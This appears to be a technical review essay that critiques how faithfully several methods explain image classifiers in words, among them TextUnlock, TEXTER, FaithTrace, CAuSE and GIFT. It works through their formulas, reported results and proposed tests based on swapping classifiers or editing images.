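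Sammani and Deligiannis tested the map by fitting it on 900 classes and then classifying pictures from the other 100, with all 1,000 class names as options. For a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, the top answer was right 33.3% of the time, compared with 13.0% for the previous best method. For a ViT-B/32 transformer, the figure was only 2.7%. Explanations depend on how the map treats unfamiliar text, so these results suggest that their reliability varies widely between classifiers.

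The system uses GPT-2 to write sentences. At each step it takes 512 likely next tokens, scores each continuation against *z*, and adjusts some extra input vectors so that GPT-2 is more likely to produce the high-scoring ones. It writes 20 sentences this way and keeps the one with the highest score for the picture under CLIP, a model unrelated to the classifier.

The paper's leading example is a leatherback turtle that a classifier labelled "volcano". The explanation mentions fire, lava flows and "a bright red glow". Sammani and Deligiannis infer that the classifier is not robust to shifts in colour. They may be right, and recolouring the picture would have tested this. But the photograph contains no lava. Features that line up with the volcano weights will also line up with texts close to "volcano" in the text encoder's space, such as "lava". This is a language prior, because the word comes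 from what usually goes with the class name. The paper's list of failures includes a picture with jars in the background that produced "caffeine" and "garlic". Sammani and Deligiannis think this is probably because those words lie near "jars".

### Matching the classifier's probabilities

TextUnlock maps the features into the space of a text encoder, again one trained without pictures. Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025), in *Unlocking Text Capabilities in Vision Models*, described the mapping first, and the 2026 paper gave it its name. The mapped vector *m(z)* gets a cosine similarity *s_i* with the text vector of each class name. Training adjusts *m* so that these similarities reproduce the original classifier's probabilities *o_i*, by minimising

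$$L = -\sum_i o_i \log\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

over ImageNet's training pictures. The targets are the classifier's own outputs, so no labels are necessary. The converted classifiers lost about 0.2 percentage points of accuracy on average across some 40 models. A ResNet-50, for instance, went from 76.13% to 75.80%. After training, any phrase can be compared with *m(z)*, and the same mapping also serves to build concept bottleneck models, which classify by way of scores for named concepts.

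Sammani and colleagues say that this training preserves the classifier's "reasoning process" as well as its distribution of outputs. The accuracy figures support only the claim about outputs. For a single picture, the loss depends only on the mapped vector, the class-name vectors and the classifier's probabilities, so the probabilities determine the best possible *m(z)*. If the heron classifier that relies on water and the one that relies on the neck both gave the bird in the lake 90% "heron" and 10% "goose", perfect training would produce the same mapped vector for both, and so the same explanation.

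Imperfect training softens this conclusion, since some trace of the features may survive. The runner-up probabilities soften it too, because they can reflect the cue. For example, a classifier that relies on water might give more probability to gulls, which would move "water" up the list.

The four methods differ in whether the classification head has any influence on the text.

| Method | What the map connects | Fitted on | Does the head influence it? |
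|---|---|---|---|
| Text-To-Concept | features to CLIP's image vectors | 20% of ImageNet's training pictures | no |
| TExplain | features to a language model's input | 14 million picture-text pairs | no |
| Zero-Shot Natural Language Explanations | class-name vectors to class weights | 1,000 names and their weights | yes, through the weights |
| TextUnlock | features to class-name vectors | ImageNet's training pictures, without labels | yes, through the probabilities |

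### Grading explanations by similarity

Most of these papers also use similarity to evaluate the finished text. Sammani and Deligiannis avoid word-overlap scores and use three kinds of measure, chosen to reflect faithfulness as best they could. CLIP-Score measures how well the sentence fits the picture. LPIPS measures the perceptual difference between the original picture and a new one that Stable Diffusion generates from the sentence. The third measure runs both pictures through the classifier and takes the cosine similarity of their feature vectors.

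All three metrics reward a good caption. For the heron in the lake, "a grey heron standing in shallow water" would score well on each, whether the classifier relied on the bird, the water or both. The system had also already used CLIP-Score to choose among its 20 sentences, which partly explains its lead on that metric for a ResNet-50, 30.56 against at most 28.53 for the supervised generators.

The feature comparison is the only measure that involves the classifier, and it showed no clear advantage for the new method. For the ResNet-50, the new method scored 0.708 and four versions of the supervised generators scored between 0.703 and 0.710. For DINOv2-B, a transformer, the new method scored 0.314 and the supervised versions scored between 0.354 and 0.362. The supervised generators' CLIP-Scores are identical for every classifier tested, so their texts apparently did not change with the classifier.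 Sentences written without the ResNet-50 therefore recreated its features about as well as sentences built from them. Sammani and Deligiannis reply that cosine similarity captures only the direction of a vector and is a poor measure of meaning, though their method also uses it to rank candidate words.

Adding the 15 best-scoring concepts to each class name improved the predicted class weights, raising the ResNet-50's accuracy with those weights from 63.4% to 73.7%. This is decent evidence that the concepts are distinctive of their classes.

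For TextUnlock, Sammani and colleagues turned the features into sentences and compared them with human captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The best classifier scored higher than a captioning system built on CLIP on CIDEr (17.9 to 14.6) but lower on BLEU-4 (1.6 to 2.6). They concede that nobody knows the true content of a feature vector and offer the captions as the best available approximation. This seems a reasonable test of what the features encode, and an encoder trained on ImageNet labels evidently retains a good deal of information about scenes beyond those labels. The comparison doesn't show whether the classification head uses any of that information to predict a given label.

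A concept bank filled with typical features of the right class will also make almost any selection from it look sensible. In the TEXTER paper, the bank contained 130 descriptions for each predicted class, written by language and vision-language models. On 100 pictures classified by a ResNet-50, phrases drawn at random from the bank had a CLIP-Score of 0.2050, compared with 0.2073 for Text-To-Concept's phrases and 0.2271 for TEXTER's. The comparison favours TEXTER because it scores the phrases against synthetic images that TEXTER generates.

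### Testing for language priors

Some TextUnlock outputs come from the words in the class name. Sammani and colleagues report that "drake", the male duck, produced "Rihanna" and "lyric", because the text encoder associates the word more strongly with the singer Drake than with the bird. "African grey", a parrot, produced "Ethiopian" and "purple". They estimate that such words contribute only about 0.01% of the prediction score, and a word list tailored to ImageNet reduces the problem.

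Less obvious cases are harder to dismiss, but the class names could also explain them. For the hammerhead shark, one of the top concepts was "lobster hammer", which the paper treats as a reference to the shape of the head. The "hammer" in the name would explain it equally well. For "dumbbell", the top concept was "lift arm on the side". This matches a documented bias, because training pictures of dumbbells often show an arm lifting them, but anyone would also associate lifting with the word "dumbbell".

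A classifier swap could separate the two explanations. It needs two classifiers with the same class names that rely on different cues:

1. Train classifier A on pictures where herons nearly always stand in water, and classifier B on pictures where the backgrounds are random.
2. Edit some pictures to confirm that replacing the water changes A's label and not B's.
3. Fit a separate map for each classifier, with the same text encoder, language model and concept bank.
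4. Take pictures of herons in water that both classifiers label correctly, and count how often each set of explanations mentions water.

If both classifiers' explanations mention water equally often, the words probably come from the picture, the class name or the language model. If A's explanations mention it more often, the method has detected a real difference between the classifiers. That difference should be larger than the one between two copies of A trained from different random starts, because explanations can also vary for reasons unrelated to the cue.

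A stricter version of the test uses two classifiers with the same encoder but different heads. Text-To-Concept and TExplain must fail it, because neither uses the head. TextUnlock can pass only to the extent that the two classifiers' probabilities differ. The method based on class weights could pass, since different heads give it different weights to learn from.

Weight randomisation is a cruder check. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced it for heatmaps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and checked whether the heatmap changed. Some popular methods produced nearly the same heatmap, which therefore could not have reflected what the network had learned. The equivalent for textual explanations is to randomise the classifier, refit the mapping from features to words, and check whether the explanations still seem sensible.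 Without refitting, any method would produce nonsense, because the old mapping would be applied to scrambled features. Passing would be only a minimum requirement, because a captioning system built on the classifier's encoder would also stop producing sensible captions when the encoder was randomised, even if its captions had never named a cause of the prediction.

Renaming the classes would be a more revealing test for methods that learn from class names. Swapping the names "heron" and "toaster" changes neither the classifier's computation nor the causes of its outputs, so an explanation of those causes should still mention the heron's neck or the water. But TextUnlock, fitted to the renamed classifier, would move the heron's mapped vector towards "toaster" and probably give slots and bread as the reason.

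The papers on TExplain, Zero-Shot Natural Language Explanations and TextUnlock report neither a controlled swap nor a test of how randomising a classifier changes its explanations. The closest experiments show that the maps and weights matter for accuracy, but they don't examine the explanations. When Sammani and Deligiannis randomised their own map, accuracy on new classes fell to 0.2%. Sammani and colleagues did the same for TextUnlock, and one classifier's accuracy dropped from 81.5% to 0.1%. They also shuffled a classifier's weights across its classes before applying it to photographs of places, and accuracy fell to 0.24%, compared with 10.6% to 14.4% for intact classifiers.

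Sammani and Deligiannis also compared the concepts for three classifiers that all recognised the same great white shark. "An underwater scene" was among the top five for two convolutional networks, while the top five for the transformer BEiT-L included only "large, predatory fish" and body parts such as jaws and teeth. If the concepts reflect the cues each classifier used, BEiT-L should be better than the other two at recognising a shark on a plain background. Without that check, the difference could equally come from the maps, which were fitted separately for each classifier. For a tench, BEiT-L's top concept was "10 legs", which they attribute to the way the transformer cuts the fins into patches.

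A controlled swap would not be difficult to set up, but Waterbirds, the obvious dataset, is unsuitable for some of the methods. Sammani and colleagues note that TextUnlock cannot convert a classifier trained on Waterbirds, because two class names are too few to learn a useful map from. TExplain doesn't have this limitation. In the TExplain paper, Taghanaki and colleagues announce an experiment with an altered set of cat and dog pictures, in which a classifier would learn features that occur together, but they give no results. They cite the 2018 sanity checks as a reason for caution about existing tools, and they recommend further checks to ensure that biases in the language model do not shape TExplain's explanations.

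## Measuring a description's effect inside the network

A phrase can closely match a picture's features even if the classifier didn't use what the phrase describes. Four methods therefore measure or intervene on the classifier's internal values to connect their descriptions to the prediction. They must then translate those values into language. Either step can fail separately, but most doubts concern the translation.

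### Describing the influential neurons

Wojciechowski and colleagues start from neurons, the units that compute a network's internal values. They work with convolutional networks, where each neuron is a filter that scans the picture for a pattern. The result is an activation map, a grid with high values wherever the pattern appeared. Their method turns the most influential neurons into text in four steps:

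1. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) takes the score of the predicted class and divides it among the neurons, working backwards layer by layer. The ten neurons with the largest shares go into the explanation.
2. MILAN, an existing annotation tool, describes each of these neurons. It finds the training pictures that activate the neuron most and writes a short caption for the pattern in them, such as "rounded edges".
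3. A three-by-three grid over the activation map supplies the position. Every cell where the activation exceeds half its maximum counts, and simple rules merge cells into phrases such as "lower half".
4. GPT-4 turns the resulting record of class, descriptions and positions into a paragraph.

The rule for dividing relevance in the first step is

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{a_{ij}}{\sum_k a_{kj}}\,R_j$$

where *R_j* is the relevance of neuron *j* in the later layer, and *a_ij* is the activation of neuron *i* multiplied by the weight that connects it to *j*. If *j* has a relevance of 6, and its only two inputs contributed 2 and 1 to it, they receive 4 and 2.

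The main evidence for the method is the masking test, in which annotators used each text to choose neurons and the researchers switched them off. With the new method's text, the label changed in 66% of cases, about three times as often as with a caption or an NLX-GPT explanation. The probability of the original label fell by 0.34 on average, compared with 0.06 and 0.07 for the other two. Each additional neuron chosen using the new method's text added to the fall, while nearly all of the fall with the other texts came from the first neuron.

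Switching neurons off is an intervention on the network, so a changed output shows that the neurons mattered, but not that their descriptions are accurate. MILAN bases a neuron's description on the training pictures that activate it most, but the neuron may respond to something else in the picture being classified. Suppose a neuron's top training pictures all show water, and in a photograph of a barn it responds to the ripples of a metal roof. Switching it off might change the label, and that change would be counted as evidence for "water".

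The last step can also hide or reinterpret a surprising cue. The prompt tells GPT-4 to leave out any detected objects that do not fit the class, such as "animal heads" for "dentist", and never to mention the omission. If animal heads had pushed a picture towards "dentist", a developer would want to know. The prompt does keep features with an indirect link to the class, such as a similar colour or texture. One explanation of the label "volcano" described the gusher of water detected by a neuron as a gusher "which could be interpreted as lava".

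When annotators compared the texts with the underlying records, they found that 8% of the texts contained invented information and 44% left information out. Wojciechowski and colleagues expected omissions because they had asked GPT-4 for a summary. With Llama 3 70B instead, the share of texts with invented information rose to 46%.

The method's lead in the covering test is harder to interpret because its texts name positions such as "lower half" and the rival texts do not. This could help annotators cover a larger or better-chosen area without learning anything about the pattern that mattered. In the reverse test, annotators left only the named regions visible. The label changed in 66% of cases, compared with 80% for captions and 84% for NLX-GPT, so the regions in the text were usually not enough to produce the prediction. All these rates come from a ResNet-18 with 41.4% accuracy. A weak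 classifier probably makes many predictions by a narrow margin, so a better one might change its label less often.

### From six neurons to a synthetic image

TEXTER, the system that gave "whisker spots" for the cat, also begins with influential neurons, but it connects them to words through a synthetic image. Yamauchi and colleagues rank the neurons by integrated gradients:

$$s_j=z_j\cdot\frac{G_j(z/M)+G_j(2z/M)+\dots+G_j(z)}{M}$$

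Here *z* is the picture's feature vector, and *G_j* is the slope of the class logit with respect to neuron *j*. The formula averages this slope over *M* = 100 steps from a baseline, in this case a vector of zeros, to *z*. It then multiplies the average by the total change in neuron *j*, which is *z_j*.

The averaging matters when a neuron's effect levels off. Suppose the logit rises one for one with a neuron until the neuron reaches 1, then stays flat. If the neuron's value is 4, the slope is zero, yet the logit would be 1 lower without the neuron. The average slope from 0 to 4 is 1/4, and multiplying it by 4 gives the correct contribution of 1. With a linear head, the contribution of *z_j* is exactly *z_j* times its class weight, and the contributions and the constant add up to the logit.

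TEXTER keeps the six highest-ranked neurons and adjusts an image over 512 rounds to raise the sum of their activations. It holds fixed how strongly each level of detail is present, so the image keeps some statistics of natural photographs. Yamauchi and colleagues call the result a concept image. TEXTER cuts six patches from it, passes them through the classifier's encoder and the aligner, and compares the outputs with the candidate phrases. The phrases with the highest average similarity become the explanation.

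On transformers, this procedure failed at first. Their neurons tend to mix several patterns, so six of them do not isolate what mattered. The remedy was a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a feature vector as a much longer list in which most entries are zero:

$$\Psi(z)=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(z-b_{\mathrm{pre}})\big)$$

Training adjusts the weights so that a second matrix can rebuild *z* from this list as accurately as possible. In TEXTER, the list is eight times as long as *z*, and TopK keeps the largest 10% of its entries. A ResNet-50's 2,048 numbers therefore become 16,384, with at most 1,638 of them nonzero. Because each picture can use only a few entries, each entry tends to respond to one recognisable pattern. TEXTER then ranks these entries instead of the original neurons. The rebuilt vector never matches *z* exactly, so the explanation cannot include anything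 the autoencoder loses, even if it affected the logit.

Yamauchi and colleagues checked the concept images by feeding them back to the classifiers. For 1,000 ImageNet pictures, they counted how often the classifiers gave the concept image the same label as the original photograph. The classifier versions marked DINO learned their features without labels.

| Classifier | Same label, no sparse autoencoder | Same label, with sparse autoencoder |
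|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 92% | 80% |
| ResNet-50 | 92% | 83% |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 79% | 48% |
| ViT | 11% | 99% |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 8% | 89% |

For the ViT, a standard vision transformer, the autoencoder raised agreement from 11% to 99%. This gain shows that six entries are enough to produce the label when a synthetic image activates them strongly. But the logits matched less closely than the labels, with a cosine similarity of only 0.44 between the ViT's concept images and the photographs.

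The check also leaves open whether a concept image captures what was special about one photograph. TEXTER picks units that support "heron" and builds an image to excite them, so the classifier should label that image a heron whichever heron photograph TEXTER started from. In another example, a classifier labelled a picture of a water snake "stick insect", and TEXTER returned "slender antennae" and "slender body segments". Yamauchi and colleagues conclude that the classifier had mistaken twigs in the background for an insect's limbs. They could have tested this by removing the twigs. When they set the target class to "water snake", the same picture gave "slithering through vegetation" and "venomous look". TEXTER's phrases change with the target class, which Text-To-Concept's cannot, but anyone might write the same phrases after hearing only the class name.

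TEXTER relies on the aligner and on similarity from the concept image onwards, so the objections to those apply here too. In the supplement, Yamauchi and colleagues concede that semantic scores such as CLIP-Score "do not directly measure causal faithfulness" because a plausible description may not reflect the evidence the model used. Their own results support this, since each method scored best on the kind of image it takes its words from. TEXTER led on CLIP-Score when descriptions were compared with its own concept images, but Text-To-Concept led when they were compared with the original photographs, with 0.3174 to 0.3108 on the ResNet-50.

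The supplement also reports an intervention on pictures, in which an existing model, CLIPSeg, locates the region that fits each phrase. The experimenters then add the best-fitting regions to a blank image, or delete them from the original, and track the class score. For the ResNet-50, the average score during insertion was 0.490 with TEXTER's phrases and 0.482 with random phrases from the same list. During deletion, where lower is better, it was 0.280 with TEXTER's phrases and 0.300 with random ones. The gains are small for this classifier and somewhat larger for others, such as the DINO ResNet-50, which scored 0.549 against 0.508 during insertion. Many of the pictures contained several objects, and the list mixed phrases for all the predicted classes, so a method could gain credit by naming anything on the right object. Another limit, which Yamauchi and colleagues acknowledge, is that masking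 cannot distinguish "cat body" from "striped pattern" because the two cover nearly the same pixels.

### Who writes the candidate phrases

TEXTER and its successor, FaithTrace, choose from a concept bank of 130 phrases. GPT-3.5 receives the name of the predicted class and writes 100 phrases about such objects in general. Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, also receives the picture and writes 30 phrases about its contents. Phrases have one to three words and must not name the class. The prompts cover context as well as parts of the object, giving "forest" as an example for lemurs, so a bank for "heron" would probably include water.

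Suppose most of the heron photographs in the training set came from one website and had its logo in a corner, and the classifier learned to rely on the logo. The list of candidate phrases would probably not include it. GPT-3.5 has no basis for associating herons with the logo. Qwen2.5-VL might detect it, but the prompt asks for features that help to identify a heron. Every method that ranks phrases would still return a top-ranked phrase, which would not show that the true cause was missing from the list.

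Some of the phrases cannot describe any picture. The top explanations from earlier methods included "distinctive chirping sound" for a bee eater, which is a bird, and "distinctive ribbit sound" for a bullfrog. Yamauchi and colleagues accept that the bank limits what the method can explain. They suggest treating uniformly low similarities or unstable rankings as a sign that the bank needs more phrases. This might identify a bank with few suitable phrases, but not one that lacks a phrase for the logo and contains typical heron features that fit the picture well.

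MILAN's descriptions do not have this restriction because they are based on the pictures that activate a neuron, not on the name of the predicted class. A neuron that detects the logo could therefore get an accurate description. In the neuron-based method, expectations about herons affect the explanation later, when GPT-4 discards whatever doesn't seem to fit.

### Ranking phrases by their effect on the logit

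FaithTrace, which Yamauchi and colleagues published in May 2026, gave the phrase "orange mottled plumage" for the brambling. It calculates how the class logit would change if the picture's features moved slightly towards a phrase. This requires a direction in the classifier's feature space for every phrase, which the aligner supplies.

Let *h* = *Wz* + *b* be the picture's features after alignment, *ĥ* the same vector scaled to length 1, and *t* the phrase's CLIP vector, also of length 1. Their cosine similarity is *s* = *ĥ* · *t*. Differentiating *s* with respect to *z* gives the direction in which the similarity grows fastest:

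$$v_t=\frac{1}{\lVert h\rVert}\,W^{\top}(t-s\,\hat h)$$

The term in brackets is the phrase's vector minus the part that already points the same way as the picture. *W*ᵀ carries the remainder back into the classifier's own space. FaithTrace scales *v_t* to length 1 and calls the result *v̂_t*. A small step of size *ε* along it changes the logit by

$$g_c(z+\varepsilon\hat v_t)-g_c(z)\;\approx\;\varepsilon\,\nabla g_c(z)\cdot\hat v_t$$

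where *g_c* is the head's function for class *c*. The product on the right, without *ε*, is the directional derivative of the logit. FaithTrace uses it as the phrase's influence score and returns the phrases with the highest positive scores. With a linear head, the gradient ∇*g_c* is simply the list of class weights *w_c*.

This ranking can reverse the order by similarity, as in the following example. Let *W* be the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, and let *b* = 0. The picture's feature vector is *z* = (4, 3), which has length 5, so *ĥ* = (0.8, 0.6). The class weights are (1, 0), so only the first feature affects the logit.

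Text A has the vector (0.6, 0.8), and the picture has the vector (0.8, 0.6). Their similarity is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. Subtracting 0.96 times the picture's vector from the text's vector leaves (−0.168, 0.224). Scaling the result to length 1 gives (−0.6, 0.8), and multiplying that by the class weights gives an influence of −0.6.

Text B has the vector (1, 0) and a lower similarity, 0.8. Subtracting 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) from its vector leaves (0.36, −0.48), which becomes (0.6, −0.8) when scaled to length 1. The influence is +0.6. Text-To-Concept would choose A, and FaithTrace would choose B.

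The class weights therefore affect the ranking, so two classifiers with the same encoder but different heads can get different explanations. This means FaithTrace could pass the stricter classifier-swap test, which Text-To-Concept necessarily fails.

### FaithTrace's results

Yamauchi and colleagues evaluate explanations with two measures derived from the influence score. The directional score is the influence score of the phrase a method returns. The influence curve uses larger steps, from 1% to 32% of the length of *z*, and measures how much the classifier's confidence rises when the features move towards the phrase (insertion) and falls when they move away (deletion). Confidence here means the gap between the class's logit and the highest logit among the other classes, converted to a number between 0 and 1.

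The table below gives results for a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The first two columns of figures are for each method's top phrase. The last two cover its top three phrases, with the changes summed over six step sizes.

| Method | Mean directional score | Share of negative scores | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random phrase from the bank | −0.041 | 85.5% | 0.002 | 0.009 |
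| Text-To-Concept | 0.014 | 39.0% | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| TEXTER | 0.031 | 25.4% | 0.010 | 0.022 |
| FaithTrace | 0.060 | 3.6% | 0.032 | 0.048 |

FaithTrace leads in the first column because it picks the phrase with the highest directional score, which is what that column measures. All four methods choose from the same bank of 130 phrases, so no other method could beat it on that measure. The 3.6% of negative scores come from pictures for which no phrase in the bank had a positive score.

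The figures for the other methods are more informative, because those methods did not optimise the score. For the DINO ViT-S/8, TEXTER's top phrases had negative scores 62.5% of the time, worse than Text-To-Concept's 48.7%. Yet in TEXTER's own check, 89% of concept images kept the label for this classifier, which had seemed a good result. The same research team's two tests of faithfulness therefore gave conflicting results for the same system, and neither paper has an independent standard to settle which is right.

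The influence curves are a test partly separate from the directional score. With a linear head, the class's own logit changes by exactly the directional score times the step size, so the new information comes from the rival classes. FaithTrace's phrases raised confidence for all five classifiers, which shows that the phrases favour the predicted class over its rivals rather than just raising every logit. The effects on the ResNet-50 were small, probably because it was already very confident about most of the pictures. Its deletion total of 0.048 over six steps is an average fall of 0.8 percentage points.

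Deletion is weak evidence by itself, because any large enough shift may disturb the features and reduce confidence. For the DINO ViT-S/8, moving away from random phrases lowered confidence by a total of 0.132, but moving towards them also lowered it, by 0.073.

### What a positive derivative leaves open

A directional derivative describes what would happen if the features changed, while an explanation should describe what produced the actual prediction. The water-dependent classifier might still label a heron on a lawn "heron". Adding water to the features would raise the logit, so "standing in shallow water" could get a high score even though the picture contains no water. Deletion has the same problem because, with a linear head, moving the features away from "water" lowers the logit by the same amount whether or not there was any water to remove.

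In the small case, text C has the vector (0, −1) and a similarity of −0.6, so it points away from the picture's features. Yet it has the same direction as text B, (0.6, −0.8), and the same influence, +0.6. Exact ties are much more likely here than in a real network, because two features allow only two possible directions. A text with the vector (0.8, 0.6) would match the picture perfectly, but subtracting the shared part would leave nothing, so it would have no direction and no score.

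In this simplified setting, the sign of the score follows a simple rule. It is positive when

$$w_c\cdot t \;>\; s\,(w_c\cdot\hat h)$$

that is, when the text lines up with the class weights better than its resemblance to the picture would predict. Text A has 0.6 on the left and 0.96 × 0.8 = 0.768 on the right, so it falls short. The rule suggests why 85.5% of random phrases had negative scores, although language models had written every one of them to fit the class. A photograph that the classifier recognises easily already lines up well with the class weights, and few phrases can improve on it. Among pictures that the ResNet-50 had misclassified, the share of negative scores for random phrases dropped to 65.0%, which fits this account. A negative score may therefore mean only that the picture has more of a feature than the phrase can add.

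The aligner can also introduce error. As with Text-To-Concept, it can link a heron's shape to water if most herons in its training pictures stood in water, which would distort the direction for "standing in water". Suppose the features are one number for shape and one rather unreliable number for water, and the class weights are (1, 0), so water has no effect on the logit. The aligner would use both numbers to predict water, so the phrase's direction might be (0.8, 0.6), with an influence of 0.8. But adding a real lake to the photograph would move the features along (0, 1) and leave the logit unchanged.

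Yamauchi and colleagues check the directions visually by shifting a picture's features a long way towards a phrase and synthesising an image to match the new features. For "perched on rock", the image shows rock-like textures, and for "vibrant blue plumage", it shows blue, feather-like structures. The images suggest that these directions have roughly the right meaning, but three examples aren't enough to rule out that the directions also contain something else, such as the shape of a bird.

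An explanation of this kind would be most useful for misclassified pictures. In the paper's main example, a classifier labelled a jay "little blue heron". Text-To-Concept returned "bird in motion", with a directional score of −0.009, and TEXTER returned "foraging behavior", with −0.011. FaithTrace returned "wetland habitat", with 0.059. Most of the training pictures for the little blue heron show wetlands, so Yamauchi and colleagues conclude that a spurious link with the background caused the error.

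This is a reasonable hypothesis. The score supports the claim that wetland features would raise the heron logit, to the extent that the aligner represents them correctly. It does not establish that the jay's picture contained such features or that they outweighed the others. The phrase came from a bank written for the label "little blue heron", so it was a likely candidate whatever the photograph showed. Colour is an obvious alternative explanation, since many jays are blue and TEXTER had given "dark blue-gray plumage" as a cue for the same class. Replacing the background and recolouring the bird, one at a time, could distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports no such edits.

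FaithTrace is therefore better than similarity for finding candidate causes. It rules out phrases that would not affect the logit, and the phrases it identifies are specific enough to test on edited pictures, though its scores don't replace those tests.

### Swapping internal states to train an explainer

*CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) trains a text generator to behave like the classifier it explains. The classifiers take a picture together with a text, and they decide whether a meme is offensive, decide whether a picture supports a statement, or answer a question about a picture. The method works on the encoder's feature vector, so in principle it could also be applied to classifiers that take only pictures.

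The explainer passes this feature vector through a small network into GPT-2, which writes the explanation. During training, an aggregator adds up the scores that GPT-2 gives to every word in its vocabulary and converts the total into a vector the same length as the feature vector. A copy of the classifier's head then predicts a label from this new vector.

Training minimises four loss terms at once. The first trains GPT-2 to match example explanations, which people wrote for two of the datasets and GPT-4o wrote for the memes. The second makes the copied head give the same label probabilities as the original. The third keeps the two heads' weights close. The fourth uses interchange interventions, a technique from research on causal models of neural networks.

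In an interchange intervention, researchers run one input through the head and record the activations of some neurons. They then run a second input while forcing those neurons to keep the recorded values. The output comes from a mixed internal state that neither input would produce alone. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues make the same swap in the original head and in the copy, and train the explainer to reduce the difference between the outputs. They swap a random 20% of the neurons at each training step. In their example, the original head gives three labels probabilities of 0.56, 0.24 and 0.20 after the swap, while the copy gives 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31.

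This is stricter than imitating the classifier's answers, because two systems can agree on ordinary inputs and still respond differently when someone changes their internal values. The explainer is a "causal abstraction" of the classifier if matching interventions always lead to matching outputs. The paper gives a proof that training achieves this in an idealised case with two neurons and heads with identical weights. In that case, the chain through GPT-2 and the aggregator returns the original feature vector, so the two heads receive the same input.

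Even if the proof carried over to real networks, it would apply to the vectors and not to the meaning of the words. If the words "neck" and "water" were exchanged in GPT-2's vocabulary without changing any numbers in the system, the explanations would contain "water" wherever they had contained "neck". The copied head would still give the same labels and respond to swaps in the same way, because the aggregator's input is only the numbers. Only the first training term would change, because it compares the text with the example explanations. The wording therefore still comes from what people, or GPT-4o, thought a good reason would be.

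The paper's causal metric has the same gap. For each test item, it finds the most similar item that the classifier labels differently. It then shifts the first item's feature vector until the classifier assigns that other label, feeds the shifted vector to the explainer, and checks whether the explainer's label changes to match. The final score combines this agreement with the share of outputs that contain a usable label. The full method had the highest score in ten of the twelve combinations of four classifiers and three datasets. For one classifier on the memes, it scored 51.5, compared with 40.7 when training left out the swaps and the matching of weights. For another, the full method scored 25.1 and the reduced version scored 45.2.

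These scores measure whether the explainer's labels match the classifier's, but they don't test the reason given after the label. For example, the classifier predicted that a picture supports the statement "A juggler is performing outdoors". The explainer produced the same label, with the reason "because several people are standing in front of a building". This explanation would pass a test of agreement even though the reason does not include juggling.

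One further evaluation does examine the classifier's reasons, using LIME to estimate them. A multimodal language model was given the words and image regions that LIME had marked as influential, and it ranked the explanations by how well they reflected these features. The full method averaged 1.01 to 1.15 points on the three datasets, where 2 means a clear win and 1 means that all versions are equally good. The two reduced versions scored 0.67 to 0.98. The advantage is small, and it depends on both LIME and the language model's rankings being accurate.

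Bandyopadhyay and colleagues see the most value in explanations that differ from human reasons. In one example, a classifier was asked whether a picture showed a storm. It answered yes, and the explainer wrote "yes because it is black and white". The researchers suggest that the classifier may have relied on the lack of colour instead of the clouds. Testing the classifier on a colour version of the picture would show whether its answer changes.

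## Editing images to test an explanation

Adding colour to the storm picture would show whether the classifier relied on the lack of colour. Putting the jay on a new background would show whether the wetland led to the label "little blue heron". These edits directly change what is described in the explanation, so no aligner is needed to translate between features and text. But one edited picture reveals little about the classifier's general behaviour, so researchers edit many pictures and average the results.

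### The effect of a concept

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, proposed an average for this purpose. For a concept *C* that is either present or absent, the causal concept effect is

$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C,f)=\mathbb{E}_g[f(I)\mid do(C=1)]-\mathbb{E}_g[f(I)\mid do(C=0)]$$

Here *f(I)* is the classifier's output for image *I*, and 𝔼 is the average over images. *do*(*C* = 1) means adding the concept to an image rather than selecting images that already have it. The subscript *g* is the process that makes the images, such as pasting in an object or repainting part of the scene. Different processes can give different values for the same classifier and concept.

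The definition assumes that the process can change one concept without changing the others. Goyal and colleagues note that this assumption fails when concepts exclude each other. For example, an editor who puts a heron in a lake also has to remove the lawn it was standing on.

Their simplest experiment shows why editing the images matters. Each picture contained one bar, and the classifier had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In the training set, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. The classifier still learned to ignore colour, and it gave the same answer when the experimenters recoloured a bar. The CaCE of colour was therefore zero, despite colour's strong correlation with orientation.

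TCAV, the method introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, gave colour the maximum score of 1.0 on the same classifier. TCAV learns a direction for a concept from labelled examples, then counts how often a small step in that direction would raise the class score. FaithTrace's influence score is also a directional derivative, so the result is a reason for caution about that method too. However, FaithTrace gets its directions from text and keeps the size of the effect, while TCAV counts only its sign.

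### Counting changed labels

Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues (2024), in *GIFT*, built a system that writes general explanations of a classifier and tests them with edits. It handles classifiers with two labels, 0 and 1, and edits each test picture once. If the picture *x* contains the concept *c*, the edit removes it and produces *x*⁻ᶜ. If not, the edit adds it and produces *x*⁺ᶜ. With *M(x)* for the label, the effect on one picture is

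$$\mathrm{ICE}_c(x)=\begin{cases}M(x)-M(x^{-c}) & \text{if } x \text{ contains } c\\ M(x^{+c})-M(x) & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

and CaCE is the average of these values. Each value is 1, 0 or −1.

The second measure is the probability that the concept is a necessary and sufficient cause of a label *y*, or PNS. Zablocki and colleagues estimate it as

$$\mathrm{PNS}_{c,y}=\frac{A+B}{N}$$

where *N* is the number of pictures. *A* counts the pictures that contain the concept, have label *y*, and lose that label when the editor removes the concept. *B* counts those that lack the concept, have the other label, and switch to *y* when the editor adds it. In each counted picture, the label is *y* with the concept and something else without it. The concept is thus both necessary and sufficient there, given everything else in that picture.

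Take 100 pictures, 50 of which contain the concept. Removing it changes 20 labels from 1 to 0 and 2 labels from 0 to 1. Adding it to the other 50 changes 10 labels from 0 to 1. The PNS for class 1 is (20 + 10)/100 = 0.30. The PNS for class 0 is 2/100 = 0.02, because in two pictures the concept was keeping the label at 0. CaCE is (20 − 2 + 10)/100 = 0.28, which is the difference between the two:

$$\mathrm{CaCE}_c=\mathrm{PNS}_{c,1}-\mathrm{PNS}_{c,0}$$

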